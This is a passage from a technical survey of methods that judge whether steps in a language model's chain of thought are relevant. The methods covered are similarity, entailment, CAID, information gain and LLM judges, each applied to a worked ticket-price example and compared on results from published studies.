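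Changing one number in a long passage would barely move its embedding, but such a small change can greatly affect a model's accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) took correct conclusions, removed the sentences that gave away the final answer, and inserted the remaining text as the first step of a new attempt. In a second version, they shifted the correct answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in that text. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 distilled model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B.

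Large changes in wording can also matter little. *Small Edits, Big Consequences* (2025) gradually rewrites coding tasks, first by masking the function's name and then by substituting jargon, and measures how far the model's explanation moves from its original one. More than half of the explanations that moved by 0.30 or more (measured as 1 minus cosine similarity) still came with code that passed the original tests. The paper calls such drift "narrative noise". The same caution applies to a step's distance from the question, though the paper doesn't measure that.

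### Asking what a step is about

An entailment model allows a more specific comparison. It takes a premise and a hypothesis and estimates the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or is neutral. To test relevance, the step must be the premise, and the hypothesis must describe what a relevant step would be about. Testing whether the question entails the step would measure validity instead, so it would accept the irrelevant step that Mr. Doe paid 400 dollars, which the ticket problem entails.

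Wan, Jia and Li (2025), in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, do this for multiple-choice questions. Their hypothesis has the form "the sentence is talking about …", and they build it from the answer $A$ that the chain supports, which four large models determine by vote. For a chain of $T$ sentences $r_i$, relevance is the average probability of entailment:

$$\text{Relevance} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} P\big(r_i \text{ entails “the sentence is talking about } A\text{”}\big)$$

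If a question asks why people play the guitar and the chain's answer is "making music", sentences about making music score high. But a chain that consistently supports a wrong option scores just as high, because the hypothesis comes from the chain's own answer. A sentence that rules out another option scores low, even though elimination is a sound way to answer a multiple-choice question. Wan and colleagues therefore compute a separate score for such sentences.

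Their results suggest that high relevance is not a reliable sign of good reasoning. On commonsense questions where Mistral-7B was already confident before it reasoned, its chains were more relevant by this measure but included less reasoning against the alternatives. Wan and colleagues interpret this as confirmation bias. Some of the initial confidence was in wrong answers, which were hard to overturn through reasoning.

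For the ticket problem, an answer-based hypothesis about "476 dollars" would fit only the last line. One built from the question, such as "this sentence is about what Mr. Benson paid", would be better because it would probably separate Doe's bill from Benson's 480 dollars, which similarity does badly. The discount step would still be hard to classify because it mentions neither Benson nor a payment. Adding the earlier steps to the premise would supply that context, but those steps already discuss Benson's bill, so the premise could entail the hypothesis whatever the new step said.

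### Comparing the shape of two chains

Entailment models also underlie the Alignment Score, which Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought as a Lens*, use to compare a model's chain with a reference chain. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with the alignment $\alpha_i$ above. For each pair of statements within a chain, an entailment model gives probabilities for entailment, contradiction and neutrality. Their entropy measures how undecided the model is:

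$$H_{ij} = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

This is 0 if the model is certain of one label and about 1.58 if all three are equally likely. A chain of $n$ statements has $n(n-1)/2$ such values. Wang and colleagues rescale them to add up to 1, which gives a distribution $p$, and obtain $p_{\text{ref}}$ from the reference in the same way. With $m$ as the average of the two distributions, the score is

$$100\,(1-D), \qquad D = \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12 \text{KL}(p\,\|\,m),$$

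where $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,m) = \sum p \log_2 (p/m)$ measures how far $p$ departs from $m$. Suppose each chain has three statements, and the rescaled entropies are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the reference but 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the model. Then $D$ is about 0.15 and the score is 85.

This calculation compares two patterns of uncertainty. It does not compare a step with the question or with the corresponding step of the reference. A pair of statements has an entropy of 0 if one certainly follows from the other, but also if they certainly conflict. A chain could therefore score 100 against a reference on an unrelated topic.

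The printed formula also doesn't match all the reported results. A chain with a single pair has only one entropy, which rescales to 1, so it should always score 100. But the reported averages for such chains are between 75 and 82, so the actual computation must differ from the printed formula.

Across eight models, the average score correlates strongly with standard benchmarks (0.83 to 0.88), so it reflects something about a model's capability, but it doesn't identify which step is at fault. People also play a smaller part in choosing the references than the paper's phrase "human-preferred" suggests. A strong language model writes the candidates, a filter removes those with wrong answers, a second model ranks the rest, and people inspect 5% of the selected chains.

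Wang and colleagues look for particular faults by counting thematic shifts, which are pairs of neighbouring steps whose cosine similarity is below a threshold. *Chasing Consistency* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, set the threshold at 0.5. In three-step chains, the shift rate was 72% for GPT-4 and 2% for GPT-Neo-2.7B, although GPT-4 solves about 95% of GSM8K problems and GPT-Neo about 1%. Low similarity between neighbours is evidently not a sign of poor reasoning. A step that adds something new differs from the one before it, while repetition keeps steps similar. Nearly 20% of GPT-Neo's chains contained exact repetition.

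The 2026 version sets the threshold at 0.563, the tenth percentile of similarities between neighbouring steps in chains generated by LLaMA-2-13B. This adapts the threshold to the encoder, but a tenth of the pairs in the calibration set count as shifts however good the reasoning is.

### Four signals and three actions

Lee and Yu's Context-Aware Information Density (CAID) combines similarity to the question with other signals. It needs no reference solution and no training. It uses two small existing models, an encoder $E$ with 22 million parameters and the language model GPT-2 Small with 124 million. In the table, $S_t$ is the current step, $Q$ the question, and $C_{t-1}$ all the text before the step. PPL is perplexity, a measure of how poorly GPT-2 predicts a text.

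| Signal | Measure | Limit | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to previous step | $\cos(E(S_t), E(S_{t-1}))$ | above 0.85 | prune |
| Similarity to question | $\cos(E(S_t), E(Q))$ | below 0.25 | prune |
| Information density | $\log \text{PPL}(S_t) / \text{length}(S_t)$ | below 0.1 | merge |
| Change in context | $1 - \cos(E(C_{t-1}), E(C_{t-1} \oplus S_t))$ | below $0.03 \times 0.95^t$ | merge |

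The symbol $\oplus$ means that the step follows the earlier text. Pruning deletes a step. Merging uses a language model to combine the step with the preceding text in fewer words, but only if the two are similar enough and the preceding text isn't already too dense. Otherwise a new step begins. CAID keeps every step that crosses none of the limits. The distinction between pruning and merging matters because deleting the steps with little change in context lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points in Lee and Yu's compression test.

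Measuring similarity to the previous step catches duplicates and paraphrases that immediately follow the original. It misses a restatement three steps later, which the repetition score of Golovneva and colleagues would catch because it compares a step with every earlier one. Comparing only adjacent steps can also mistake parallel calculations for repetition. For example, "Mr. Doe paid 10 × 40 = 400 dollars" and "Mr. Benson would pay 12 × 40 = 480 dollars" have nearly the same form. If their cosine similarity exceeded 0.85, CAID would delete the step about Benson because it comes second.

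Similarity to the question catches plain changes of subject. With the invented cosines from before, the limit of 0.25 is low enough to keep both the discount step, at 0.3, and Doe's bill, at 0.8. The signal avoids most harmful deletions because it removes few steps. Among the original steps of GSM8K solutions, CAID marked only 15 for pruning as irrelevant and 169 as too similar to the previous step, while it marked about 11,700 for merging.

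Information density is meant to catch wordy, predictable steps, but its formula mainly penalises long ones, because it takes the logarithm of perplexity, which is already an average per token, and divides it by length again. Suppose GPT-2's average surprise per token is 3 on the natural-log scale. A step of 10 tokens has a density of 0.3 and passes, while an equally unpredictable step of 40 tokens has a density of 0.075 and fails. This fits Lee and Yu's finding that information density helps most with circular checks, which are long sentences in their examples. It should do little to catch a calculation that the model has split into many tiny steps.

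The fourth signal catches steps that add almost nothing to the text so far. In one of Lee and Yu's examples, a solution calculates 44/11 = 4 and then states that each child's ticket costs 4 dollars. But the signal measures how much a step changes the text's embedding, not whether it advances the solution, so a sentence about photosynthesis would pass easily. Adding this signal still improved detection of the irrelevant remarks that Lee and Yu planted in solutions, presumably because those remarks reuse the solution's vocabulary.

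The limit on this signal shrinks along the chain because later steps normally change the context less, but it may not shrink fast enough. If the encoder roughly averages over the text, a step added to a context ten times as long rotates the embedding about a tenth as much. For small angles, 1 minus the cosine grows with the square of the angle, so the measured change falls to about a hundredth. Between step 3 and step 30, however, the limit falls only to a quarter. Useful steps in the middle of a long chain would then look like candidates for merging. Lee and Yu tested CAID on grade-school mathematics and short commonsense and science questions, where this problem hardly arises.

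Moving the first limit between 0.80 and 0.90 or the second between 0.20 and 0.30 made little difference on that material. Lee and Yu expect that code or legal text might need different limits.

### Following similarity along the chain

Drift happens over several steps, so comparing each step with the one before it is a weak way to detect it. If every step has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the previous one, each move turns the embedding by about 26 degrees. Three moves in the same direction add up to about 78 degrees, which leaves a cosine of about 0.22 with the starting point, even though no single move looks like a change of subject. Plotting each step's similarity to the question would show this drift as a steady decline.

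Sound reasoning can also become less similar to the question as it proceeds, because intermediate results replace the question's terms. The ticket problem mentions Mr. Benson, concert tickets and a discount, but the last step may read only "480 − 4 = 476". In algebra, a model may replace an expression in $x$ with a new variable $u$ and work in $u$ for a page.

The closest measurements compare steps with the end of the chain instead of the question. Liao and colleagues sampled 64 chains from each of two models on 60 AIME problems, started a new step at each "Alternatively", and compared every step with the model's final conclusion. Similarity was highest for the first step and then gradually declined. They suggest that the model explores paths that lead away from the conclusion before it returns. The pattern may also arise partly because the first step and the conclusion both tend to restate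 the problem. The curves pool right and wrong chains, so they can't be used to tell whether similarity declines faster in failing chains.

*Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) analyzes correct and incorrect chains separately. It uses the internal representations of Qwen2.5-32B to measure how similar the correct answer is to the question and all the steps so far, taken together. This similarity generally rises along the chain, but the curves for correct and incorrect chains are hard to tell apart. So whether similarity rises or falls depends heavily on what one compares, and a change in similarity is weak evidence about whether the answer will be right.

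A fall in similarity to the question would be stronger evidence of drift if it were unusually steep for that kind of problem and that point in the chain. Another partial remedy is to accept a step that is close to either the question or an earlier step. "480 − 4 = 476" would then match the steps that produced 480 and 4. But the step about Doe's 400 dollars would also count as an earlier step, so any further calculation about Mr. Doe would match it just as well.

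## Measuring how much a step helps to predict the answer

Information gain measures how much easier the answer is to predict after a step than before it. It comes closer to showing whether a chain uses the 400 dollars on Mr. Doe's bill, which similarity to the question can't show. A scoring model, often different from the one that wrote the chain, reads the text up to a certain point and estimates the probability of the answer. It then reads one more step and estimates again. If the probability stays the same, the step has not helped the scoring model predict the answer, however closely the step resembles the question.

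### The gain of a single step

Information theory measures uncertainty about an outcome $Y$ as entropy. The information that $X$ carries about $Y$ is how much this entropy falls when one learns $X$. Computing it requires the true probabilities, which nobody has for sentences. The definition also does not account for whether anyone can use the information, so an encrypted solution carries as much information as a readable one.

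V-information avoids both problems by replacing the true probabilities with the best predictions that a chosen family of models, $\mathcal V$, can make. If $f[x](y)$ is the probability that a model $f$ gives to $y$ after reading $x$, the remaining uncertainty is

$$H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal V} \mathbb E\big[-\log f[x](y)\big],$$

and the V-information from $X$ to $Y$ is $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$, where $\varnothing$ is an empty input. This is an average over a whole dataset. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) adds a pointwise version for a single pair:

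$$\text{PVI}(x \to y) = \log g[x](y) - \log g'[\varnothing](y).$$

Here $g$ is a model trained to predict $y$ from $x$, and $g'$ is one trained to predict $y$ without any input. Although the average cannot be negative, the pointwise value can be, because $g$ may assign $y$ a lower probability given a particular $x$ than $g'$ does.

Prasad and colleagues apply this to reasoning. If $\hat a$ is the answer that the chain arrives at, the information gain of step $s_i$ is

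$$\text{gain}_i = \log g[s_1,\dots,s_i](\hat a) - \log g[s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}](\hat a).$$

One model can supply both terms, since its training data contain chains cut off at different points.

The ticket problem illustrates the calculation. The probabilities below are invented, and the scoring model's input includes the question as well as the steps. The gains are in bits because the logarithms are base 2.

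| Text read so far | Probability of "476" | Gain of the newest step |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 0.20 | |
| … and step 1 (Mr. Doe's bill) | 0.20 | 0 |
| … and step 2 (480 dollars before discount) | 0.50 | 1.32 |
| … and step 3 (discount of 4 dollars) | 0.95 | 0.93 |

The gains add up to the total change, because each intermediate probability cancels:

$$\log_2\frac{0.20}{0.20} + \log_2\frac{0.50}{0.20} + \log_2\frac{0.95}{0.50} = \log_2\frac{0.95}{0.20} \approx 2.25 \text{ bits}.$$

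This measure correctly ranks the steps that similarity misranked, giving the discount a high score and Doe's bill a score of zero. Step 4 states the answer but can add at most 0.07 bits, because the answer is already almost certain after the first three steps. A low gain can therefore mean that a step is irrelevant, or only that its content was already easy to predict.

### What the scoring model reads

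Whether the scoring model is given the question matters a lot. In the version by Prasad and colleagues, the model is given only the steps. On EntailmentBank, it predicts the conclusion that the chain is meant to prove. On GSM8K, it predicts the question followed by the chain's answer, so the question is part of the target rather than the input.

This probably gives Doe's bill a positive gain. Without the question, the scoring model first gets the ticket price of 40 dollars from step 1, and that price helps to predict 476. The target on GSM8K adds to the problem because Prasad and colleagues average the log-probability over all of its tokens, and a question of 50 tokens easily outweighs an answer of one or two. A step can then score well by making the question's wording easier to predict, and step 1 repeats a name and two numbers from the question. To that extent, the measure is again checking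 whether a step is on topic.

Their final runs also use only the two previous steps as context, because this separated sound from damaged chains slightly better than using all previous steps. The gains of the individual steps then no longer sum to the total gain, because each time the window moves forward, an old step drops out of the scoring model's context and the model starts from a different probability than the one it had just reached.

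### Do sound chains gain at every step?

Prasad and colleagues tested the basic idea on EntailmentBank. They took human-written chains, inserted one useless sentence into each, and counted the chains in which every step had a positive gain. They expected even good chains to fail this test sometimes, so they also checked whether the gains of every two or three consecutive steps had a positive sum. The table gives the percentage of chains that passed.

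| Chains | Every step | Every two steps | Every three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 72.7 | 87.7 | 92.0 |
| With an irrelevant sentence | 38.6 | 73.4 | 82.8 |
| With a repeated sentence | 36.4 | 69.4 | 80.7 |
| With a paraphrased sentence | 35.3 | 70.5 | 81.4 |

The difference between sound chains and those with an irrelevant sentence is 34 percentage points for single steps, but only 14 for pairs and 9 for triples. Wider windows avoid penalizing a useful step whose benefit comes late, but they also fail to detect an irrelevant sentence next to a useful one.

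Zero is evidently a poor threshold for flagging individual steps, since it would flag at least one step in over a quarter of the sound chains. And if the planted sentence leaves the other steps' gains unchanged, it had a positive gain itself, and would be missed, in about 53% of the chains that would otherwise pass (38.6 divided by 72.7). Prasad and colleagues also note that gains can differ greatly from one problem to another, which makes it hard to find one threshold that works for all of them.

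The scoring model in this test was T5-large, which had been trained on correct chains from the same dataset. Such chains don't always exist, so the researchers compared trained models with off-the-shelf ones. Training GPT-2 XL raised the rank correlation between its scores and the presence of an irrelevant sentence from 0.60 to 0.65. LLaMA-7B, which is several times larger, reached 0.68 without this training. A larger general model can apparently replace a small specialised one, and far larger open models are now easy to obtain.

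### Information about the correct answer

Ton, Taufiq and Liu (2024), in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory*, measure gain toward the correct answer instead of the chain's own. Their framework treats a problem as a sequence of basic operations, such as an addition followed by a multiplication. An operation is "unidentifiable" for a model if no combination of the operations in its training data produces it. The central assumption is that once a solution requires such an operation, the model's path separates from the correct one and carries no further information about the correct answer. If $Y$ is that answer and $X_j$ is the question with the first $j$ steps, then from the failed step onward

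$$I(Y; X_j \mid X_{j-1}) = \mathbb E[\log p(Y \mid X_j)] - \mathbb E[\log p(Y \mid X_{j-1})] = 0.$$

To estimate this quantity, Ton and colleagues cut each chain after every step, attach the correct answer, and train a "supervisor" model to predict the answer from the text before it. A step's gain is how much adding that step to the input reduces the supervisor's prediction error. Since the input includes the question, a step gets no credit for copying facts from it. The method needs correct answers but no labels on individual steps. Finding out which operation a model is bad at also requires sorting the steps by operation and averaging their gains over many problems.

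The first test used artificial chains in which five operations transform a list of five numbers. Each of five simulated models failed at a different operation. The gain stayed positive up to the faulty step and then fell below zero. (The true quantity cannot be negative on average over all chains, but this test looked only at chains with wrong answers.)

One simulated model failed at step 3 exactly when a number produced by step 2 was above 150. An outcome reward model, a classifier that predicts from a partial chain whether the final answer will be right, flagged step 2 as the error because the failure was already predictable at that step. Information gain classified 96% of the simulated model's steps correctly and falsely flagged 6% of the sound ones. The outcome reward model classified 77% correctly and falsely flagged 54% of the sound ones.

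For a more realistic test, Ton and colleagues asked Llama-3-8B to calculate 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y for numbers up to 100,000. The model got these right 80%, 98% and 42% of the time, and the gains were 0.67, 0.24 and 0.027. The last step had the most errors and the lowest gain, as it should. But a correct sum would also score low if the supervisor could already add the two earlier results. The gain also didn't follow accuracy on the first two steps, since 3x scored higher than 2y even though the model got it right less often.

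The other two tests used word problems. For GSM8K, GPT-4 rewrote solutions so that every multiplication was wrong, for example "12 * 2 = 46". The researchers then selected chains so that multiplication and subtraction both appeared in every chain with a wrong answer and in none with a right one. For PRM800K, they used the human labels only to check the results. The table compares the average gain with the outcome reward model's average estimate of the chance that the final answer is correct.

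| Dataset | Type of step | Information gain | Predicted chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Addition | 0.99 | 0.46 |
| | Multiplication (always wrong) | 0.026 | 0.024 |
| | Division | 1.05 | 0.38 |
| | Subtraction | 1.06 | 0.013 |
| PRM800K | Labelled positive | 0.168 | 0.744 |
| | Labelled neutral | −0.011 | 0.745 |
| | Labelled negative | 0.058 | 0.734 |

On GSM8K, information gain identifies only multiplication as a source of errors, while the classifier also flags subtraction because it appears in the same chains. Information gain is less reliable on individual steps than on average, since it flagged 95% of the wrong steps but also 62% of the correct ones.

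The subtraction result also fits badly with the theory. Subtraction occurs only in chains with a failed multiplication, and it comes after the failure in all three examples that Ton and colleagues print. By their theorem, those later subtractions should add no information, but their average gain is 1.06. This suggests that steps after a wrong number can still help to predict the answer.

The most interesting result for finding irrelevant steps comes from PRM800K, where steps labelled neutral had the lowest average gain, even lower than wrong steps. The neutral label covers steps that are ambiguous, subtly misleading, or technically valid but poor, so this suggests that information gain depends on a step's usefulness and not only on its truth. But Ton and colleagues left out the neutral steps when they tested the classification of individual steps. On the remaining steps, half of them correct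 and half wrong, information gain was right 74% of the time, compared with 69% for the outcome reward model.

### Certainty in place of the correct answer

Several later methods try to do without the correct answer. *Think or Not?* (2025) takes a list of candidate answers $a_1, \dots, a_l$ and measures how much a step reduces the entropy over them:

$$\Delta I_i = H_{i-1} - H_i, \qquad H_i = -\sum_{k} P(a_k \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_i)\,\log P(a_k \mid q, s_1,\dots,s_i).$$

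A step that lowers the entropy has made the model more certain, but not necessarily of the right answer. Suppose a model gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and a step moves the probability of the correct one to either 0.9 or 0.1, equally often. The entropy falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 in both cases. But the log probability of the correct answer falls by 0.74 bits on average, because it rises by only 0.85 bits in the first case and falls by 2.32 in the second.

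Gonzàlez I Català, Montañez and colleagues (2026), in *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption*, examined how often certainty and correctness go together in 16 open models. For each chain, they correlated the model's uncertainty about the answer with how low a probability it assigned to the correct one. A positive correlation means that the correct answer becomes more probable as uncertainty falls. On GSM8K, the correlation was −0.30 for the base version of Gemma-2-9B, which was trained only to predict text, and 0.64 for the version trained to follow instructions. For a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.80 on GSM8K but −0.77 on competition algebra. Falling uncertainty is therefore a reasonable sign of progress on problems that a model can handle, but it is misleading on problems that are too hard for the model, which is where a check for drift would be most useful.

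Knowing the correct answer doesn't fully solve this. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* used a separate model, Qwen3-8B, to process solutions to competition problems step by step. The model's uncertainty at the position of the answer usually fell more in correct chains than in incorrect ones. But the log-probability of the correct answer, on which information gain depends, did not consistently separate correct chains from incorrect ones and was often higher for the incorrect ones. The two groups cover different problems, which may hide some of the effect of the steps. Still, this result is the most direct evidence against relying on that probability.

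Two other methods look at how predictable the step's own words are. *Making Slow Thinking Faster* (2025) proves that the information a step $S_j$ carries about the answer $A$, given all the other steps, is at most the step's own entropy:

$$I(S_j; A \mid \text{all other steps}) \le H(S_j \mid S_{<j}).$$

A step that the model was almost certain to write can therefore add little that the other steps don't contain. But a step that is hard to predict can also be uninformative, as a sudden remark about photosynthesis would be. The bound also counts later steps as context, so if a later step says "480 − 4 = 476", the discount step adds nothing, even though the 4 came from it. *InfoDensity* (2026) similarly averages the model's uncertainty about the next token, rather than about the answer, over each step. It uses the decline of this average as a sign of quality when training models to reason more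 briefly.

Gain toward the correct output is still useful when that output is available, as in training. *CoME* (2026) uses this gain to choose training examples for a model that operates a phone. In one example, the model chose the correct action, but two of its intermediate stages had negative gains because they contained mistakes. Checking only the final action would have missed these mistakes.

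### Steps that work only together

Information gain scores each step by how much it helps to predict the answer beyond the text before it, so it undervalues steps that help only in combination. *Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the sum 3x + 2y as an example. Neither 3x nor 2y alone determines the answer. If the probability of the answer is 0.01 before either step, 0.01 after the first and 0.90 after the second, the second step gets credit for all 6.5 bits. Reversing the order gives all the credit to the other step. Definitions and lists of cases are also undervalued, because they make later steps possible but seldom reveal the answer themselves.

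The ticket chain has a milder form of the problem. Suppose it gave the discount before the full price, and the probability of "476" went from 0.20 to 0.25 and then to 0.95. The discount's gain would fall from 0.93 to 0.32 bits, and the full price's gain would rise from 1.32 to 1.93 bits. The total is the same, but a threshold of 0.5 bits would now remove the discount.

Halder and colleagues divide the information that a step and the earlier steps carry about the answer into four parts: what only the step provides, what only the earlier steps provide, what both provide (redundant), and what they provide only together (synergistic). They call a step repetitive if the redundant part is greater than a constant of at least 1 times the larger of the step-only and synergistic parts. In a test on PRMBench, a dataset that labels redundant steps, this rule was right 61.9% of the time, compared with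 about 52% for cosine similarity and 48% for an entropy-based information gain.

The estimate behind these figures is rough. A language model produces up to 50 versions of each problem with different numbers, and the method sorts the embeddings of the earlier steps, the current step and the answer into ten clusters each. That makes 1,000 possible combinations, so up to 50 examples leave nearly all of them empty. The method also measures repetition rather than irrelevance. A step with no information about the answer has no redundant information about it either, so it would not count as repetitive.

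### Persuasive steps and answers already known

A step can score very well by making a wrong answer more likely. Suppose the ticket chain reaches 480 dollars and then takes the discount off all twelve tickets, for 24 dollars in total. The probability of the wrong answer, "456", might rise from 0.05 to 0.90 while that of the correct answer, "476", falls from 0.50 to 0.05. The false step then gains 4.17 bits toward the chain's own answer, more than four times the gain from the correct discount, but loses 3.32 bits toward the correct answer. Prasad and colleagues use a separate correctness score for this reason, but that score may not detect a chain that solves a slightly different problem without error. If a model calculates p(6) instead of p(8), each useful step toward p(6) can have a high gain.

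Measuring gain toward the correct answer avoids this, but requires knowing the answer in advance. It also doesn't distinguish false steps from irrelevant ones. "12 × 40 = 470" and Doe's bill might both score zero, although the first should be corrected and the second removed.

Strong scoring models cause a different problem, because they may assign the correct answer a high probability before reading any steps. If the question alone gives "476" a probability of 0.95, the whole chain can gain at most 0.07 bits, so even essential steps look useless. *Think or Not?* finds that reasoning models that reached the right answer were often already leaning toward it before the first step, especially on questions that test knowledge. A weaker scoring model leaves more room for improvement, but it may not be able to use the steps well enough to benefit from them. The gain depends on both the step and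 the scoring model, so changing the scoring model can change which steps appear irrelevant.

The average gain per step is small in a long chain. If the answer has a probability of 0.20 before the first step, the whole chain can gain at most 2.32 bits, an average of 0.023 bits per step over 100 steps. Small errors in the estimated probabilities can easily change a step's measured gain by more than that. This limit probably explains part of the finding in *Think or Not?* that the gain per step declines as reasoning continues. Some useful steps also make the model temporarily less certain. On ProntoQA, a set of logic puzzles with two possible answers, uncertainty first rose and then fell, which the paper attributes to early steps correcting overconfidence.

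Finally, the method requires the probability that the scoring model assigns to a particular answer, which many commercial models don't provide. Prasad and colleagues instead asked GPT-3.5 to rate, from 0 to 1, how likely the steps were to lead to the answer. On 50 chains, its ratings tracked irrelevant sentences about as well as untrained GPT-2 XL did (0.56 against 0.53), but such ratings are judgements, not measured probabilities. Another option is to use an open model to score chains written by a closed one, as Qwen3-8B did for GPT-4o. The method works best when the answer has a fixed form. A proof or a piece of advice can be correctly worded in many ways, and the probability of any one wording is weak evidence of whether a step helped.

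## Asking a language model to judge each step

A judge is a language model instructed to rate or label the steps of a chain. It needs only the text, not the probabilities that information gain requires, and the instructions can describe relevance in ordinary words. Its judgments depend heavily on how the instructions define relevance and how much of the chain it is given.

### A yes-or-no verdict

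*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* checks relevance by giving the judge the problem, the earlier steps and the current step, and asking whether the draft "adds relevant information that helps to solve the problem". The judge answers yes, or no with an explanation of what failed. The correct verdict on Mr. Doe's 400 dollars is no. But the judge isn't given later steps, so it would have to give the same verdict even if one of them reused the 400 dollars for Mr. Benson's bill.

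The prompt is also slightly ambiguous because the instructions are to evaluate the "draft solution", while the draft step appears only in the headings at the end. A judge might therefore reject step 2, which is useful, because of Doe's bill in step 1.

The same prompt can produce a yes on one run and a no on the next, so the method samples several verdicts, counts yes as 1 and no as 0, and averages them into a score $s_i$ for each step. The score for a chain of $n$ steps is the geometric mean:

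$$S = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \dots \times s_n)^{1/n}$$

If 1 verdict in 10 is yes for Doe's bill and 9 in 10 are yes for each of the other three steps, the chain's geometric mean is 0.52, compared with 0.70 for the ordinary average and 0.10 for the minimum. The paper chose the geometric mean as a milder alternative to the minimum, but both give the chain a score of 0 if all ten verdicts on Doe's bill are no. In a long chain, a single low but nonzero score has little effect. Adding one step with a score of 0.1 to 99 steps with a score of 0.9 lowers the result only from 0.90 to 0.88. Finding the irrelevant step therefore requires looking at the individual scores.

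To test the judge, the researchers asked eight people to rate steps from grade-school mathematics, commonsense questions and coin-flip puzzles. The judge's relevance scores had a small positive correlation with the human ratings (p < 0.0001). The correlation is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the judge could still be wrong about many individual steps.

The human ratings were also an imperfect standard. Agreement between annotators varied widely, even on whether the arithmetic was correct, although the researchers had clarified the guidelines after a pilot. The paper suggests that people have different reasoning styles. Some of the weak correlation may therefore come from noise in the ratings rather than from the judge.

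A weak judge can still help choose between whole chains, and combining this one with other checks generally improved accuracy. In a simulation with artificial scores, the method scored 0.19 without a verifier, 0.23 with a verifier whose correlation with human judgement was 0.1, and 0.48 when that correlation was 0.5. Choosing a chain combines many noisy verdicts, but flagging a step can use only the verdicts for that step.

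The relevance scores were more systematically wrong on the coin-flip puzzles. In one puzzle, a coin starts heads up, Whitney flips it, Erika doesn't, two more people take a turn, and the question is whether the coin is still heads up. Steps in which nobody flipped the coin received lower relevance scores on average, although they are necessary in a chain that follows the coin from person to person (they matter less in one that only counts flips). Choosing chains by relevance alone lowered accuracy on these puzzles. The same error could affect other steps showing that something doesn't happen or doesn't matter, such as ruling out an answer option.

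### What counts as relevant

*What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (2025) defines relevance differently, as grounding in the question, and treats consistency with earlier steps as a separate property, coherence. Read literally, this definition could count Doe's bill as relevant, because the bill comes entirely from facts in the question. The paper also found that among chains with incorrect steps, those that remained relevant and coherent were more likely to reach the right answer.

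*Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) labels a step relevant if it contributes new information, redundant if it repeats earlier information, and irrelevant if it is unrelated to the solution. Doe's bill is new information but unrelated to the solution, so it fits both the relevant and irrelevant labels.

*MME-CoT* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a much more detailed rubric for questions about images. A step is relevant if 75% of its content relates to trying to answer the question, even if the attempt is wrong. The paper's main text gives this threshold only as "the majority". Planning, calculating, checking, summarising, restating the question, discussing the answer options and repeating an earlier relevant step all count as relevant. Irrelevant content includes descriptions of parts of the image that the question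 isn't about, unrelated thoughts and tangential information.

Under this rubric, "12 × 40 = 470" is relevant despite being false, and so is a second statement that Benson's full price is 480 dollars. Doe's bill would probably be irrelevant as a tangent. The rubric measures drift from the question well because errors and repetition don't affect the result, but it is a poor measure of how much of a chain is unnecessary.

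Jiang and colleagues tested 14 models, using GPT-4o to divide each response into steps and judge them. If $r$ is the share of relevant steps, they report

$$\text{relevance rate} = \frac{r - 0.8}{1 - 0.8},$$

which makes differences between models five times as large. In one example, the question is how many puppies in two pictures are sticking out their tongues. Two of the eight steps in the response were irrelevant, apparently the ones about an orange blanket and a purple background. The share of relevant steps was therefore 75%, but the formula turns this into a relevance rate of −25%.

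Reversing the formula gives the percentage of steps that GPT-4o judged irrelevant:

| Model | Reported relevance rate | Irrelevant steps | Irrelevant image descriptions | Irrelevant inferences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 96.8 | 0.6% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 92.9 | 1.4% | 2.8% | 0.3% |
| Kimi k1.5 | 92.2 | 1.6% | 3.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 1.6% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| QVQ-72B | 83.7 | 3.3% | 7.2% | 1.0% |
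| Mulberry | 79.0 | 4.2% | 9.8% | 0.9% |

Irrelevant steps were rare under this lenient rubric, and most of them described the image. Models were especially likely to describe too much when a question was about an everyday scene, space and time, or text in the image.

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models with long chains may be more easily distracted, but the evidence that length causes distraction is weak. QVQ-72B fits their suggestion, because its developers trained it from Qwen2-VL-72B to reason at length and its share of irrelevant steps is more than twice that of the original model. But Kimi k1.5 also writes long chains and does about as well as GPT-4o, although they tested it on only 150 of the 1,130 questions. Mulberry writes short chains and had the highest share of irrelevant steps, which they attribute to repeated words.

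The results depend heavily on the definition used. In the same work, Jiang and colleagues also count a reflection, such as a passage that starts with "Wait", as valid only if it correctly identifies a mistake or confirms a conclusion with a new insight. Only about 62% of QVQ's reflections and 72% of Kimi's were valid, even though almost all of QVQ's steps were relevant by the first measure.

### Evaluators trained on labelled steps

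A trained evaluator learns what counts as a good step from labelled examples instead of written instructions. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024) built one called ReasonEval in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*. They replaced the next-token prediction layer of existing language models with one that gives the probabilities, at the end of each step, that the step is positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct and contributes to the solution, a neutral step is correct but makes no progress, and a negative step is wrong. They trained ReasonEval on the roughly 800,000 human step labels in PRM800K.

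The scores for step $i$ come directly from these probabilities:

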